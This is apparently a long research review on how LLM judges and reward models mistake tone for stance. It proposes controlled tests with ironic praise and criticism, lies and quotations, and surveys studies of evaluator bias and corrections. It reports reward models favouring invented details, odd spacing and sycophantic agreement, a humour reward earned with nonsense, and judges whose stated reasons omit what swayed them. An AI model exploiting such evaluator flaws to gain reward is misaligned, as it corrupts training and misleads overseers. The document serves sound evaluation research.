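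Judging AI systems by how users respond to them has the same problem. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) distinguishes satisfaction from positive or negative sentiment because satisfaction depends on whether users got what they needed. A user can joke bitterly about three failed attempts and still be very happy with the fourth.

### Reward models and pairwise judges

The closest experiments on judges that choose between texts are about humour. In *HumorGen* (2026), an LLM judge picked the funnier of two jokes and matched the human consensus on 58.3% of pairs. The three human evaluators agreed with one another on only about a third of the pairs, so there was often no clear answer to match. The judge tagged 22.5% of the winning jokes as ironic. But a judge can prefer an ironic joke without understanding what its author opposes, so these results don't show whether it would recognise criticism.

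Rewards for humour have a similar limitation. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a reward based on how likely an audience model was to laugh at a conversation. The researchers wanted to stop models from earning this reward with nonsense. A fluency score caught shuffled text, but a later version of the reward that combined several signals also rejected some witty replies. Filtering out strange text can evidently remove wit too. The experiment didn't test whether the reward depended on understanding anyone's stance.

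The evidence is slightly better that a judge can evaluate an explanation of what an ironic author means. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) had several models explain articles from *The Onion* and its Australian counterpart, *The Betoota Advocate*. Gemini 3 Flash then scored the explanations, partly on whether they correctly described what the author really believed.

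On that question, the judge's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score. The correlation is based on only 23 explanations, and the human raters, who were the researchers themselves, didn't agree closely with one another. The judge was also given an explanation that spelled out an ironic reading, whereas an LLM judge that scores an ironic comment directly has to find that reading itself.

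The classification results give some reason to expect errors from reward models, but they are not enough to predict how many. The errors in StanceEval came mainly from encoders, and the larger language models behind most reward models handle indirect criticism better. A reward model may therefore contain the information needed to recognise irony without using it, much as the models tested by Guo and colleagues made little use of the information they had about a speaker's intent. Training encourages a reward model to use that information only if doing so helps predict people's preferences. If ironic text is rare in the preference data, mistakes about irony will hardly affect the training loss.

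The improvement from Zhou's prompt might not carry over to ordinary reward models either. An ordinary reward model has no separate place for instructions, so a sentence about irony would have to go into the user's request. That would change the conversation being scored, and therefore what counts as a good answer.

Irony could also affect a reward model through its training data. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) gives rules for judging whether software developers were satisfied with an AI's previous reply, and counts words such as "Great!", "Awesome" and "thanks!" as signs of satisfaction. A developer who writes "Great, now none of the tests run" could therefore be labeled satisfied, although the rules also count a new error caused by the AI as a sign of dissatisfaction. If the label is wrong, a reward model trained on it would learn to favor the reply that broke the tests, even if the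 model could recognise the sarcasm.

Developers do train models on reactions of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used people's "Love" reactions to a chatbot's messages. The version trained most strongly on them overused phrases like "bye, sending love!", and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. A system that only counts such reactions gives a sarcastic heart the same weight as a sincere one.

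## How can a test separate tone from stance?

A test can separate tone from stance by varying each independently, so that some writers express approval in negative words and others express disapproval in positive ones. Tone and stance usually match in ordinary text, so an evaluator that responds only to tone can appear to track stance, but its scores can't track both when the two conflict.

Many tests of tone also change the stance. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied how reward models respond to sentiment by having language models rewrite texts such as film reviews. In one example, "the worst movie" becomes "the best movie". This changes the reviewer's opinion as well as the tone, so a difference in reward could come from either.

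### Crossing wording with stance

Suppose Mira has drafted a report claiming that a new bus lane cut traffic across her city. In one version, she counted cars on 200 streets for a year. In the other, she counted them on one street on one Sunday. In both versions, she worries that people will call her evidence flimsy, and her manager predicts that it will settle the question. Tom, a traffic engineer, reads the draft and tells Mira either "Well, that settles it" or "Well, that's flimsy."

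| Tom's words | 200 streets for a year (Tom approves) | One street on one Sunday (Tom disapproves) |
|---|---|---|
| "Well, that settles it." | sincere praise | ironic criticism |
| "Well, that's flimsy." | ironic praise | plain criticism |

The words stay the same across each row and the evidence stays the same down each column, so the words can't explain a score difference within a row and the evidence can't explain one within a column. Every version includes Mira's worry and her manager's prediction because irony is easier to recognise when it echoes something, and this helps most with ironic praise.

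The comparisons have a precedent in CheckList, a general method for testing language software that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues adapted from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the output, such as the city named in a tweet about an airline. A directional test changes something that should move the output in a known direction. If the question is what Tom thinks, rewording what he says without changing his opinion is an invariance test. Changing the evidence while keeping his words the same is a directional test.

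Irony can make the expected answer in such a test wrong. One CheckList test adds a phrase such as "You are extraordinary" to tweets about airlines and counts a failure if the sentiment score falls by more than 0.1. After a complaint about a lost suitcase, that phrase would probably be sarcastic, so a lower score could be right.

### Calculating the two effects

The scores in this example are invented. Two LLM judges answer the question "How favourable is the author of this comment?" on a scale from 1 to 10, and each score is an average over many stories like Mira's.

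| | Sincere praise | Ironic criticism | Ironic praise | Plain criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Judge B | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The stance effect is the average score for approving authors minus the average for disapproving ones:

stance effect = (sincere praise + ironic praise) / 2 − (ironic criticism + plain criticism) / 2

For judge A, this is (9 + 7)/2 − (3 + 2)/2 = 8 − 2.5 = 5.5. For judge B, it is (9 + 3)/2 − (8 + 2)/2 = 6 − 5 = 1.

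The wording effect is the average score for positive words minus the average for negative ones:

wording effect = (sincere praise + ironic criticism) / 2 − (ironic praise + plain criticism) / 2

For judge A, this is (9 + 3)/2 − (7 + 2)/2 = 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. For judge B, it is (9 + 8)/2 − (3 + 2)/2 = 8.5 − 2.5 = 6.

Judge A's scores depend mostly on what the author thinks, while judge B's depend mostly on the wording. But both judges give sincere praise a 9 and plain criticism a 2, so a test without ironic examples would have shown no difference between them.

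Judges that make different mistakes can have the same tone and stance effects. Suppose two judges both score sincere praise 9 and sincere criticism 2. The first scores both kinds of irony 3, which is appropriately low for ironic criticism but too low for ironic praise, while the second gives both a middling 5.5. Both effects are 3.5 for each judge, so researchers should publish all four averages. The most direct way to test whether a judge mistakes admiring words for endorsement is to compare its scores for sincere praise and ironic criticism, which differ by 6 points for judge A and 1 for judge B.

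The correct wording effect may not be zero. People might think Tom is a little less hostile when he jokes than when he calls the evidence flimsy outright, so the researchers should also ask people to rate the same stories. These human ratings matter most for ironic praise, which people find harder than ironic criticism. In *Context and working memory capacity affect the processing of written irony*, an eye-tracking experiment with Chinese readers, ironic praise took significantly longer to read than ironic criticism when the context conflicted only weakly with the words.

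### Ruling out other explanations

A judge could do very well on these four versions by ignoring Tom. If it only rated Mira's evidence, giving 9 to the year-long count and 2 to the Sunday one, its stance effect would be 7 and its wording effect zero, so it would look better than judge A. Adding two versions would expose such a judge. In one, Tom reads the draft and doesn't comment, so his opinion is unknown. In the other, his sincere opinion goes against what the evidence suggests: "I know it's only one street, but I'm convinced."

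Other controls keep the admiring words but change what Tom does with them. Every control in the next table uses the Sunday count except the one with the remark alone.

| Version | Tom's own view | What he wants the listener to think |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic criticism: he says "Well, that settles it" to Mira | unfavourable | the evidence is weak |
| Lie: he says it to an editor who hasn't read the draft, because he wants it published | unfavourable | the evidence is strong |
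| Quoted praise, rejected: "Your manager says that settles it. It doesn't." | unfavourable | the evidence is weak |
| Quoted praise, accepted: "Your manager says that settles it. I agree." | favourable | the evidence is strong |
| The remark alone, with no story | unknown | unknown |

The lie matters because a judge can detect that Tom's words don't fit the facts without knowing whether he is lying or being ironic. Zhao and colleagues included a sincere story and a lie in their study of children partly to rule out a habit of choosing the opposite of whatever a speaker says. An LLM judge with the same habit would give lower scores to sincere praise as well as to ironic criticism, which would reflect a shift in its criterion rather than greater sensitivity to irony.

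Quoted praise tests whether the judge can tell Tom's opinion from someone else's. CheckList has a simple version, with sentences such as "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." Commercial sentiment systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon got between 45% and 68% of these wrong in 2019 and 2020. *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) describes a system that replaces quoted words with a placeholder, [X]. It checks separately whether the quotation is hateful and whether the surrounding text supports [X], and labels the post hateful only if both are true.

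A test should include both the accepted and the rejected quotation. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a test suite for hate speech detectors, pairs hateful sentences with harmless ones that share their wording. On sentences that quote hate to denounce it, Google's Perspective was right 15.6% of the time and SiftNinja, another commercial system, was right 79.8% of the time. SiftNinja scored higher because it labelled nearly everything harmless, and it caught only 9% of the hateful sentences. Measuring pair consistency would also have revealed this.

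The score for the remark alone serves as a baseline. Most people would probably read "Well, that settles it" as mild approval, and a judge might too. If a judge scores it 8 without the story and 7.5 with the Sunday count, the context has barely changed the judge's interpretation.

### What a judge understands and what it scores

A judge can correctly identify what Tom thinks and still give his comment the wrong score, so researchers need to ask it both what Tom thinks of the evidence and what score his comment deserves. If the score measures how accurately a comment assesses the evidence, all four original comments deserve the same high score, because Tom approves of the strong evidence and disapproves of the weak evidence.

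Taking the ironic criticism literally would lower its score, while rewarding its admiring words would raise it. The answer about Tom's view helps tell these errors apart.

| Tom's view | Score for the comment | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | The judge recognised the criticism and scored it accordingly |
| right | wrong | The judge recognised the criticism but didn't use it in the score |
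| wrong | wrong | The judge misread the comment |
| wrong | right | Two errors cancelled out, or the score didn't depend on Tom's view |

Suppose a judge scores 60 of 200 ironic criticisms too low, but gives Tom's view correctly for 45 of those 60. Those 45 errors aren't failures to recognise irony, and a better scoring instruction might fix them. The other 15 require a judge that recognises irony better. These numbers are invented, but Guo and colleagues found a similar mismatch between models' answers about a speaker's beliefs and their ratings of irony.

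A judge's overall score can be only weakly related to its scores on specific criteria. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four LLM judges rate answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The five ratings did not explain 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, or about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Most pairs of criteria also had correlations above 0.93. Some of that correlation may be real, because a stronger model's answers tend to be better in several ways, but conciseness and safety have little reason to match so closely.

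Feuer and colleagues also found that raw scores could change considerably when judges rated one criterion at a time, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. A test of irony should therefore ask for Tom's view and for the score in separate conversations, so one answer can't influence the other. A third set of conversations can ask for Tom's view and then for the score. If the scores improve, the judge could recognise the criticism but normally made little use of it. The question about Tom's view shouldn't mention irony, since a single sentence about irony reduced errors in Zhou's experiment on Chinese moderation.

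### Testing reward models

A reward model can't answer either question. A low reward for an ironic reply may also be reasonable. If Mira asks for feedback to improve the draft, "Well, that settles it" is less useful than an explanation of what is wrong with a one-day count.

A test can score the same replies under two prompts that contain the same draft. One prompt asks for satire about the draft's evidence, and the other asks for plain feedback. Researchers then compare the rewards for an ironic criticism and a plain one under each prompt. The rewards in this table are invented.

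| Reward model | Prompt asks for | Ironic criticism | Plain criticism | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | satire | 1.8 | 1.1 | +0.7 |
| X | plain feedback | 0.4 | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| Y | satire | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Y | plain feedback | 0.4 | 2.0 | −1.6 |

Under the Bradley–Terry rule, model X predicts that a rater would choose the ironic reply 67% of the time when the user wants satire and 17% of the time otherwise. Its low reward for irony in the second case therefore seems to reflect what the user needs. Model Y, however, penalises irony even when the user asked for it.

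The gaps have to come from replies to the same prompt, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't fix how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found in *Poolwise* that differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores on a set of rated replies, but almost none of the variation in human ratings of the same replies. If an ironic reply scored 1.8 under one prompt and 0.4 under another, a researcher couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the reply.

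Subtracting one gap from the other removes any such offset. For example, in an experiment on demographic bias in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), replies that a model had written for a "white" prompt received 0.331 more reward under that prompt than under an otherwise identical "black" one. Replies written for the "black" prompt also received more reward under the "white" prompt, but only 0.153 more. A constant offset in favor of the "white" prompt would have raised both gaps equally, so the 0.178 difference between them must depend on how the replies fit the prompts.

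Model X might still be choosing jokes because the prompt asks for them, without detecting whom they criticise. A stricter test compares two replies full of admiring words, one ironic criticism and the other sincere praise. One prompt asks for sarcastic criticism of the draft and the other for sincere encouragement. A model that distinguishes the two stances should prefer the ironic reply under the first prompt and the sincere one under the second, a reversal that a fixed preference for certain words can't produce.

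Model Y's result is harder to interpret. Many reward models are poor at adjusting to any requested style, so the result may have nothing to do with irony. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, wrote four replies to each of 1,097 tasks, varying features such as formality and length, and then wrote prompts that each called for one of the four. For example, one prompt about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation suited to a workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models chose the right reply over a wrong one 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and picked it out of all four 49% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The test of irony therefore needs a comparison with an ordinary change of style, such as formal and casual feedback. If model Y fails at that too, its problem is not specific to irony.

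Some reward models may barely use the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that removing the question from a problem generally changed the reward less than removing parts of the solution. But its inputs were worked solutions, which often make the question obvious. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the prompt mattered for more general requests. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation between models' average scores and people's average ratings across prompts fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Both prompts in the irony test should contain the full draft. Testing several paraphrases of each request would help rule out one unusual phrase as the cause of the result.

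A clear reversal would show that a reward model's scores depend on a reply's stance when the user's request makes stance relevant, which is what matters for training. It wouldn't prove that the model represents Tom's opinion.

### Writing and checking the stories

People have to understand the stories as intended before the stories can be used to test evaluators. Guo and colleagues had 60 people who took no part in the main experiment rate how well things had turned out in each version. The ratings fell steadily from the best outcome to the worst, as intended. This check shows that people understood the outcomes, but it doesn't test whether they recognized the irony. People also need to rate what the speaker thinks, especially when the praise is ironic, because the irony may be clear only to the researcher who wrote it.

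HateCheck is a good model for this stage. Five trained annotators labelled each of its 3,901 sentences, with very high agreement (kappa = 0.93). At least four annotators agreed with the intended label on all but 22 sentences. Röttger and colleagues removed those 22 and every other sentence built from the same templates, 173 in all. They had also decided not to test humour, because the people they interviewed didn't agree on when a joke is hateful.

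A test of irony should include some stories that people disagree about. If it keeps only the stories on which everyone agrees, it will contain only obvious irony, and evaluators will look better than they are on real comments. Outside annotators agreed with Zhou's labels on barely half of the ironic texts. When a story divides people, a judge that disagrees with the intended label hasn't clearly made a mistake. A better test would keep the disputed stories in a separate group, report the range of human answers, and check whether the evaluator's answers fall within it.

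Language models can produce the stories cheaply, but machine-written irony differs from irony written by people. In *A Multi-Aspect Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Data* by Majer, Barić and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B wrote ironic and sarcastic tweets modelled on real ones. The machine-written tweets used more words with a positive or negative tone, a particular drawback in a test of tone. Twelve people then labelled a mixture of real and machine-written tweets as ironic, sarcastic or neutral. They correctly labelled 40% of the real sarcastic tweets and 52% of the machine-written ones. For irony, the figures were 25% and 39%.

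Many of these errors confused irony with sarcasm, which doesn't matter for stance. If either label counts as correct, the published counts give an accuracy of 66% for real sarcasm and 91% for machine-written sarcasm, compared with 63% for real irony and 60% for machine-written irony. Machine-written sarcasm was therefore much easier to notice than real sarcasm, but the same wasn't true of irony. The annotators' overall agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.35.

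Rewriting existing comments avoids inventing them, but brings a different problem. A language model that turns a plain comment into an ironic one may also correct its spelling or tidy its grammar, and a reward model may respond to that. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice:

effect of irony = reward(ironic rewrite) − reward(that rewrite, made plain again)

Both texts have now been through the language model, so accidental changes such as corrected spelling should cancel out. This works if those changes are equally likely in both directions and affect the reward independently of irony. Spelling corrections plausibly meet these conditions, but changes that come with adding irony are less likely to, because making a comment ironic may add a detail or a joke that the second rewrite then removes. Annotators should compare the two texts and reject pairs that differ in substance.

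The safest approach is to use both written stories and real comments. Written stories let researchers control exactly what the words and the evidence are. Real comments show whether the results carry over, provided that the people who wrote them have explained what they meant and the evaluator can see what each comment was about. Researchers should report results for the two sets separately, because Mahato and colleagues found that success on synthetic sarcasm may not carry over to natural text.

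### Order effects and sample size

When an LLM judge compares two comments, a preference for the ironic or sincere one counts as a response to the text only if the judge picks the same comment in both orders. In the test by Usami and colleagues with equally good texts, Llama 3.1 8B always chose a winner instead of declaring a tie, but it picked the same position in both orders for 97% of the pairs and the same text for only 3%. Its choices therefore mostly reflected position, although the lack of ties could look like strong sensitivity to style. Qwen2.5 14B also nearly always chose a winner, but it picked the same text for 45% of the pairs.

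Telling a judge to declare more ties isn't a good substitute for swapping the order. When Usami and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 32B, its false preferences between equal texts fell from 26% to zero. But it also spotted a small real difference in quality only 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it called the other half ties. In a test of irony, such an instruction could hide the weak but real effects that the tie test is good at finding.

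The number of stories also limits what a test can show. Usami and colleagues calculate that after zero errors in 120 trials, the true error rate could still be about 3%. After zero errors in 20 trials, it could be about 16%. Different versions of one story aren't independent trials, since a badly written story can distort all of them. Ten stories in 14 versions therefore make 140 texts, but not 140 independent trials.

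A better method is to calculate the stance and wording effects within each story and then average each effect across stories. Suppose the wording effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 2 points. With ten stories, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the average; with 100, about 0.4 points. Ten stories would be enough to detect an effect as large as judge B's 6 points, but far too few to show that an evaluator has no wording effect.

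### Results that would show no problem

Researchers should decide before the test how large a wording effect would matter. Suppose they set the threshold at half a point above the effect in human ratings, and human ratings show no effect. If a judge's estimated effect is 0.2 points, neither an interval from −0.05 to 0.45 nor one from −1.2 to 1.6 would be statistically significant, but the first would support the conclusion that the judge has no important problem. The second would leave the question open because it includes effects well above the threshold.

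An LLM judge that doesn't mistake tone for endorsement would rate the author's stance in ironic criticism about as unfavourable as people do, and far less favourable than in sincere praise. It would not read sincere praise as ironic, and it would answer the questions about the lie and the quotations correctly. It would also give ironic and plain criticism the same accuracy score when both are correct. A reward model without the problem would reverse its preference between ironic criticism and sincere praise when the request changed, at least as reliably as it adjusts to other requests about style.

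Some apparent failures would have explanations other than confusing tone with stance. If people misread the same comments as often as the judge does, the comments probably don't contain enough information to identify the writer's stance. If a reward model gives irony a lower score only when the user wanted practical help, the lower score is appropriate.

Passing the test would show only that a judge can handle the kinds of irony tested. Röttger and colleagues similarly note that a good score on HateCheck shows that a detector lacks one particular weakness, not that it understands hate speech in general. A judge that passes on Tom's remark to Mira could still fail on a deadpan restaurant review or a joke that depends on knowing who is speaking.

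## Why does tone affect the scores, and what reduces the effect?

Tone affects scores partly because the people who label preference data respond to it, and partly because tone and substance usually go together in the text that evaluators learn from. Several remedies reduce the effect, especially for hedges and confident wording, but none works for every kind of tone, and removing one bias can strengthen another.

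### Preferences that reward models inherit

Reward models can learn raters' preferences, such as a dislike of hedges, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If the better answer in every pair is both more accurate and more confident, a reward model that scores only accuracy and one that scores only confidence will both predict every label correctly. More such pairs wouldn't show which model is right. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, treat this as a basic limit of preference data, because many different reward functions fit the same labels, however many there are.

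Developers' attempts to clean the data also affect what a reward model learns. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 words to 477. An older reward model from OpenAssistant favoured the padded answers. The developers of several newer models had curated the data to remove a preference for length. Those models penalised the padding, and sometimes scored a padded correct answer below a shorter wrong one.

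Preference data may also teach a reward model to favor the writing style of particular AI models. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models, relative to the others. The correlation between typicality and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. The Llama, Qwen and Gemma families they studied are common in public preference datasets, so familiarity is a plausible explanation. But a style could also score well because the models that write that way give better answers.

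### Features that occur together

Some judges gave credit for an added apology. They may have learned from chatbots' answers to link apologies with refusals, but the experiments tested only judges that were already trained. Training one judge on text where apologies and refusals go together, and another on text where they don't, would test this directly.

Some pairings are less obvious. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies by eight language models to posts on r/AITA, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. When the researchers asked the models for only a verdict, the verdicts had no reliable link with the length of the replies.

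A reward that favors short replies could therefore also favor sycophantic ones. The difference is small, though. An LLM judge also labeled which replies sided with the poster, so some labels may be stance errors.

### What happens inside the judge

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (July 2026) compared a judge's hidden states for the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue. They took answers to 4,500 questions, added seven kinds of cue in favourable and unfavourable versions, and had seven LLM judges rate the results from 1 to 10.

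The table shows how much the unfavourable cues changed the average score from Llama-3.1-8B, which was 5.84 without them.

| Cue | Example | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | A note that only 19% of reviewers rated the answer highly | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | A note that a known extremist provided it | −0.94 |
| Authority | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
| Verbosity | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
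| Refinement | A note that no human has reviewed it | −0.57 |
| Prestige | A label naming GPT-2 as the source | −0.38 |
| Sentiment | Emotional wording, such as "wretched, damp moss" | −0.07 |

The bandwagon effect was about 22 times as large as the sentiment effect, which was between −0.04 and −0.11 on all nine sets of questions. The favourable sentiment cue raised scores by 0.17, but it consisted of scholarly wording, such as "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", so the study provides little evidence about warmth.

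The tiny effect of emotional wording seems to conflict with the results of Lukassen and colleagues, whose judges usually rejected a clear answer once it had an emotional tone. But their judges compared two answers, and a preference too slight to change a whole-number score can still decide a comparison. The rewrites may also differ in quality. Graduate students rated Xu and colleagues' sentiment rewrites as about equal to the originals, which makes it more plausible that some of the emotional answers in Lukassen and colleagues' test lost because they were less clear.

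To study the biases inside the judge, Xu and colleagues took pairs in which a cue had changed the score by at least two points. They subtracted the hidden state for the original answer from the one for the altered answer, and summarised these differences as a single direction, v. They then changed the hidden state h at one layer while the judge was processing an answer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the size and sign of the change. For three of the unfavourable cues, a positive α lowered the scores of answers without the cue, and a negative α restored the scores of answers with the cue to near normal. Random directions of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect.

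This is good evidence that a change along v can cause biased scores, but as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, a judge may normally produce them in other ways too. The directions for different cues also overlap only partly. The direction for a different cue had less than half the effect of the matching direction, but several times the effect of a random one. Correcting one bias may therefore do little to reduce another.

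A judge's hidden states can also encode a cue that doesn't affect the score. A classifier using the hidden states separated the original answers from the unfavourable versions almost perfectly (an AUROC of about 0.97), even when the score was unchanged. Predicting which scores would fall was harder. The simplest predictor reached 0.82 on three unfamiliar sets of questions, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. Finding a representation of tone inside a judge therefore doesn't by itself show that tone affects its scores.

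### Searching for biases nobody has named

Most tests start with a bias that researchers already suspect. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to look for others. Their search has four steps:

1. A language model reads several answers to the same request, along with their rewards, and proposes features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones.
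2. Another model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both versions, and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
4. The search keeps the most promising features, asks a language model for variations on them, and tests those in turn.

A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but the LLM judge picks the version with it in less than half of the comparisons. The researchers searched for these biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which was also one of the least biased evaluators in JudgeBiasBench. They found 17 candidate biases in seven of 20 topics, and ten held up on new requests.

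One of the ten was putting three spaces between words, which the search found through a typo in a sampled answer. Spelling mistakes lowered the reward by 0.40 and repeated words by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, though Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

Prompted by another result, the researchers added invented details to answers about fictitious events. This raised the reward by 2.52 points. For a gap of that size, the Bradley–Terry rule predicts that a rater would choose the answer with the invented details about 93% of the time, but Claude chose it 16% of the time.

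The search can also propose features of tone, such as ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", which was one of the 17 candidates. But it can't find a bias that the reward model shares with the LLM judge. If Claude also favored flattery, flattering answers would win most of the comparisons, and the search would discard flattery as a candidate. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, an earlier Claude model chose flattering answers far more often than people did. Human verdicts on some of the pairs would help to detect such shared biases.

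The search also starts from features of the sampled answers, so it can easily miss rare features. When Wang and colleagues gave a reward model a known bias, the search's first step was most likely to propose that bias when the relevant feature appeared in some answers but not in nearly all or nearly none.

### Correcting the reward afterwards

Developers can reduce a known bias by retraining the evaluator on altered pairs. This worked well for some biases but not for flattery. In March 2026, Fein and colleagues proposed a method that requires fewer resources. It leaves the trained reward model unchanged and corrects its hidden state just before the final score is computed.

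To correct for hedging, they collect the last layer's hidden states for matched answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" or simply "The answer is". The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the hedging direction p. The correction removes the part of each hidden state h that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Suppose p · h is 2 for a hedged answer and 0 for the plain version, and each unit along p lowers the reward by 1.5 points. The hedge then lowers the reward by 3 points. Setting α to 1 removes the whole penalty, while setting it to 0.5 leaves a penalty of 1.5 points.

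Before the correction, all five reward models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in every model. Afterwards, the models still preferred plain answers on questions they could answer correctly but preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong, which is close to what an honest assistant's reward model should do.

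A related test showed that the right strength varies between models. The researchers labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence, and measured how closely each reward model's preference for higher labels correlated with whether it had identified the correct answer. A higher correlation is better.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
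| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

At full strength, the correction more than doubled the correlation for the Qwen model but removed useful information from the two Llama models. A developer would need labelled examples to choose α.

The method also reduced length bias and, in three of the five models, bias toward answers in a particular position. It didn't solve sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise answer correctly, the models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Agreement is often a sign of a good answer, so a single direction can't separate harmful agreement from helpful agreement. Fein and colleagues also consider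 the preference for particular models' writing styles too complex for this method. They didn't test warmth or praise.

The corrections seem to reduce accuracy only slightly. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction and fell to 69.3% with the corrections for length, position and hedging combined. The researchers' statistical test ruled out a loss of five points or more. A five-point margin is lenient, because only about five points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

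### Reasoning before the verdict

LLM judges can write out their reasoning before they answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. For the largest, with 4 billion parameters, it measured how often the verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the answers or adding a note that 90% of people preferred one.

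| Change | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claimed majority opinion | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name of the source | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant detail | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Longer wrong answer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

The average rose from about 85% to 91%. Reasoning also made this judge about ten points more accurate but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation, depending on the task. Giving the judge seven worked examples instead took much more computation and helped less.

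None of these changes involved tone, so the gain may not carry over to it. On safety questions, a detailed scoring guide helped more than reasoning. The same model was right 84.2% of the time with neither, 87.7% with reasoning, and 95.3% with the guide alone. The guide included a description of a proper refusal, so one like it may be more useful than extra reasoning for a judge that mistakes apologies for refusals.

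In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested the effect of confident wording. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries with the same content, one of which the researchers had rewritten to sound more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, the rewrite raised that summary's chance of winning by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the increase was larger, at 8 to 14 points. The researchers suggest that the judges gave assertive writing too much credit under criteria such as fluency.

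The effect almost disappeared (0 to 2 points) when the judge had to collect its evidence before scoring. The judge first writes notes on each criterion, supported by quotations, without choosing a winner. It then can't change the notes and has to base its scores on them alone.

This is promising, but Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals. When judges compared equivalent summaries without any cues, they declared ties 82% to 94% of the time with this method and almost never with the ordinary prompt. Ties are correct for equivalent texts, but the method might also hide small differences in quality, as extra ties did in the experiment by Usami and colleagues.

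### Explanations that leave out the cause

A judge's explanation may not reveal whether tone affected its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested explanations by adding labels that would be easy to mention, stating who had written each text or when. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each compared 100 pairs of answers to general questions and 100 pairs of short stories, then compared them again with the labels swapped.

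GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but 42% of the time with the dates reversed. Gemini's figures were 58% and 42%. When the labels attributed the first answer to an expert and the second to an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first 62% of the time, compared with 44% with these labels swapped. Gemini's largest shift, 22 points, came from labelling one story as human-written and the other as machine-written.

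The judges' explanations never mentioned a label and instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. With only 100 pairs, some of the smaller shifts, of 3 to 7 points, could be due to chance, but the 30-point shift is too large for that.

Using a label can be reasonable, since an answer from 1950 may well be out of date. But if there is a good reason to use the date, the judge should be able to state that reason. The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, so the labels might have come up more often in longer ones.

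The influence of tone would probably be even harder to find by reading a judge's explanation, because a judge that favors a confident answer might call it "precise", which sounds like a comment on its content. Scoring a matched pair would reveal the error. Developers who can inspect a judge's hidden states could also use a predictor like the one built by Xu and colleagues to select verdicts for human review, though it would miss some errors and raise false alarms.

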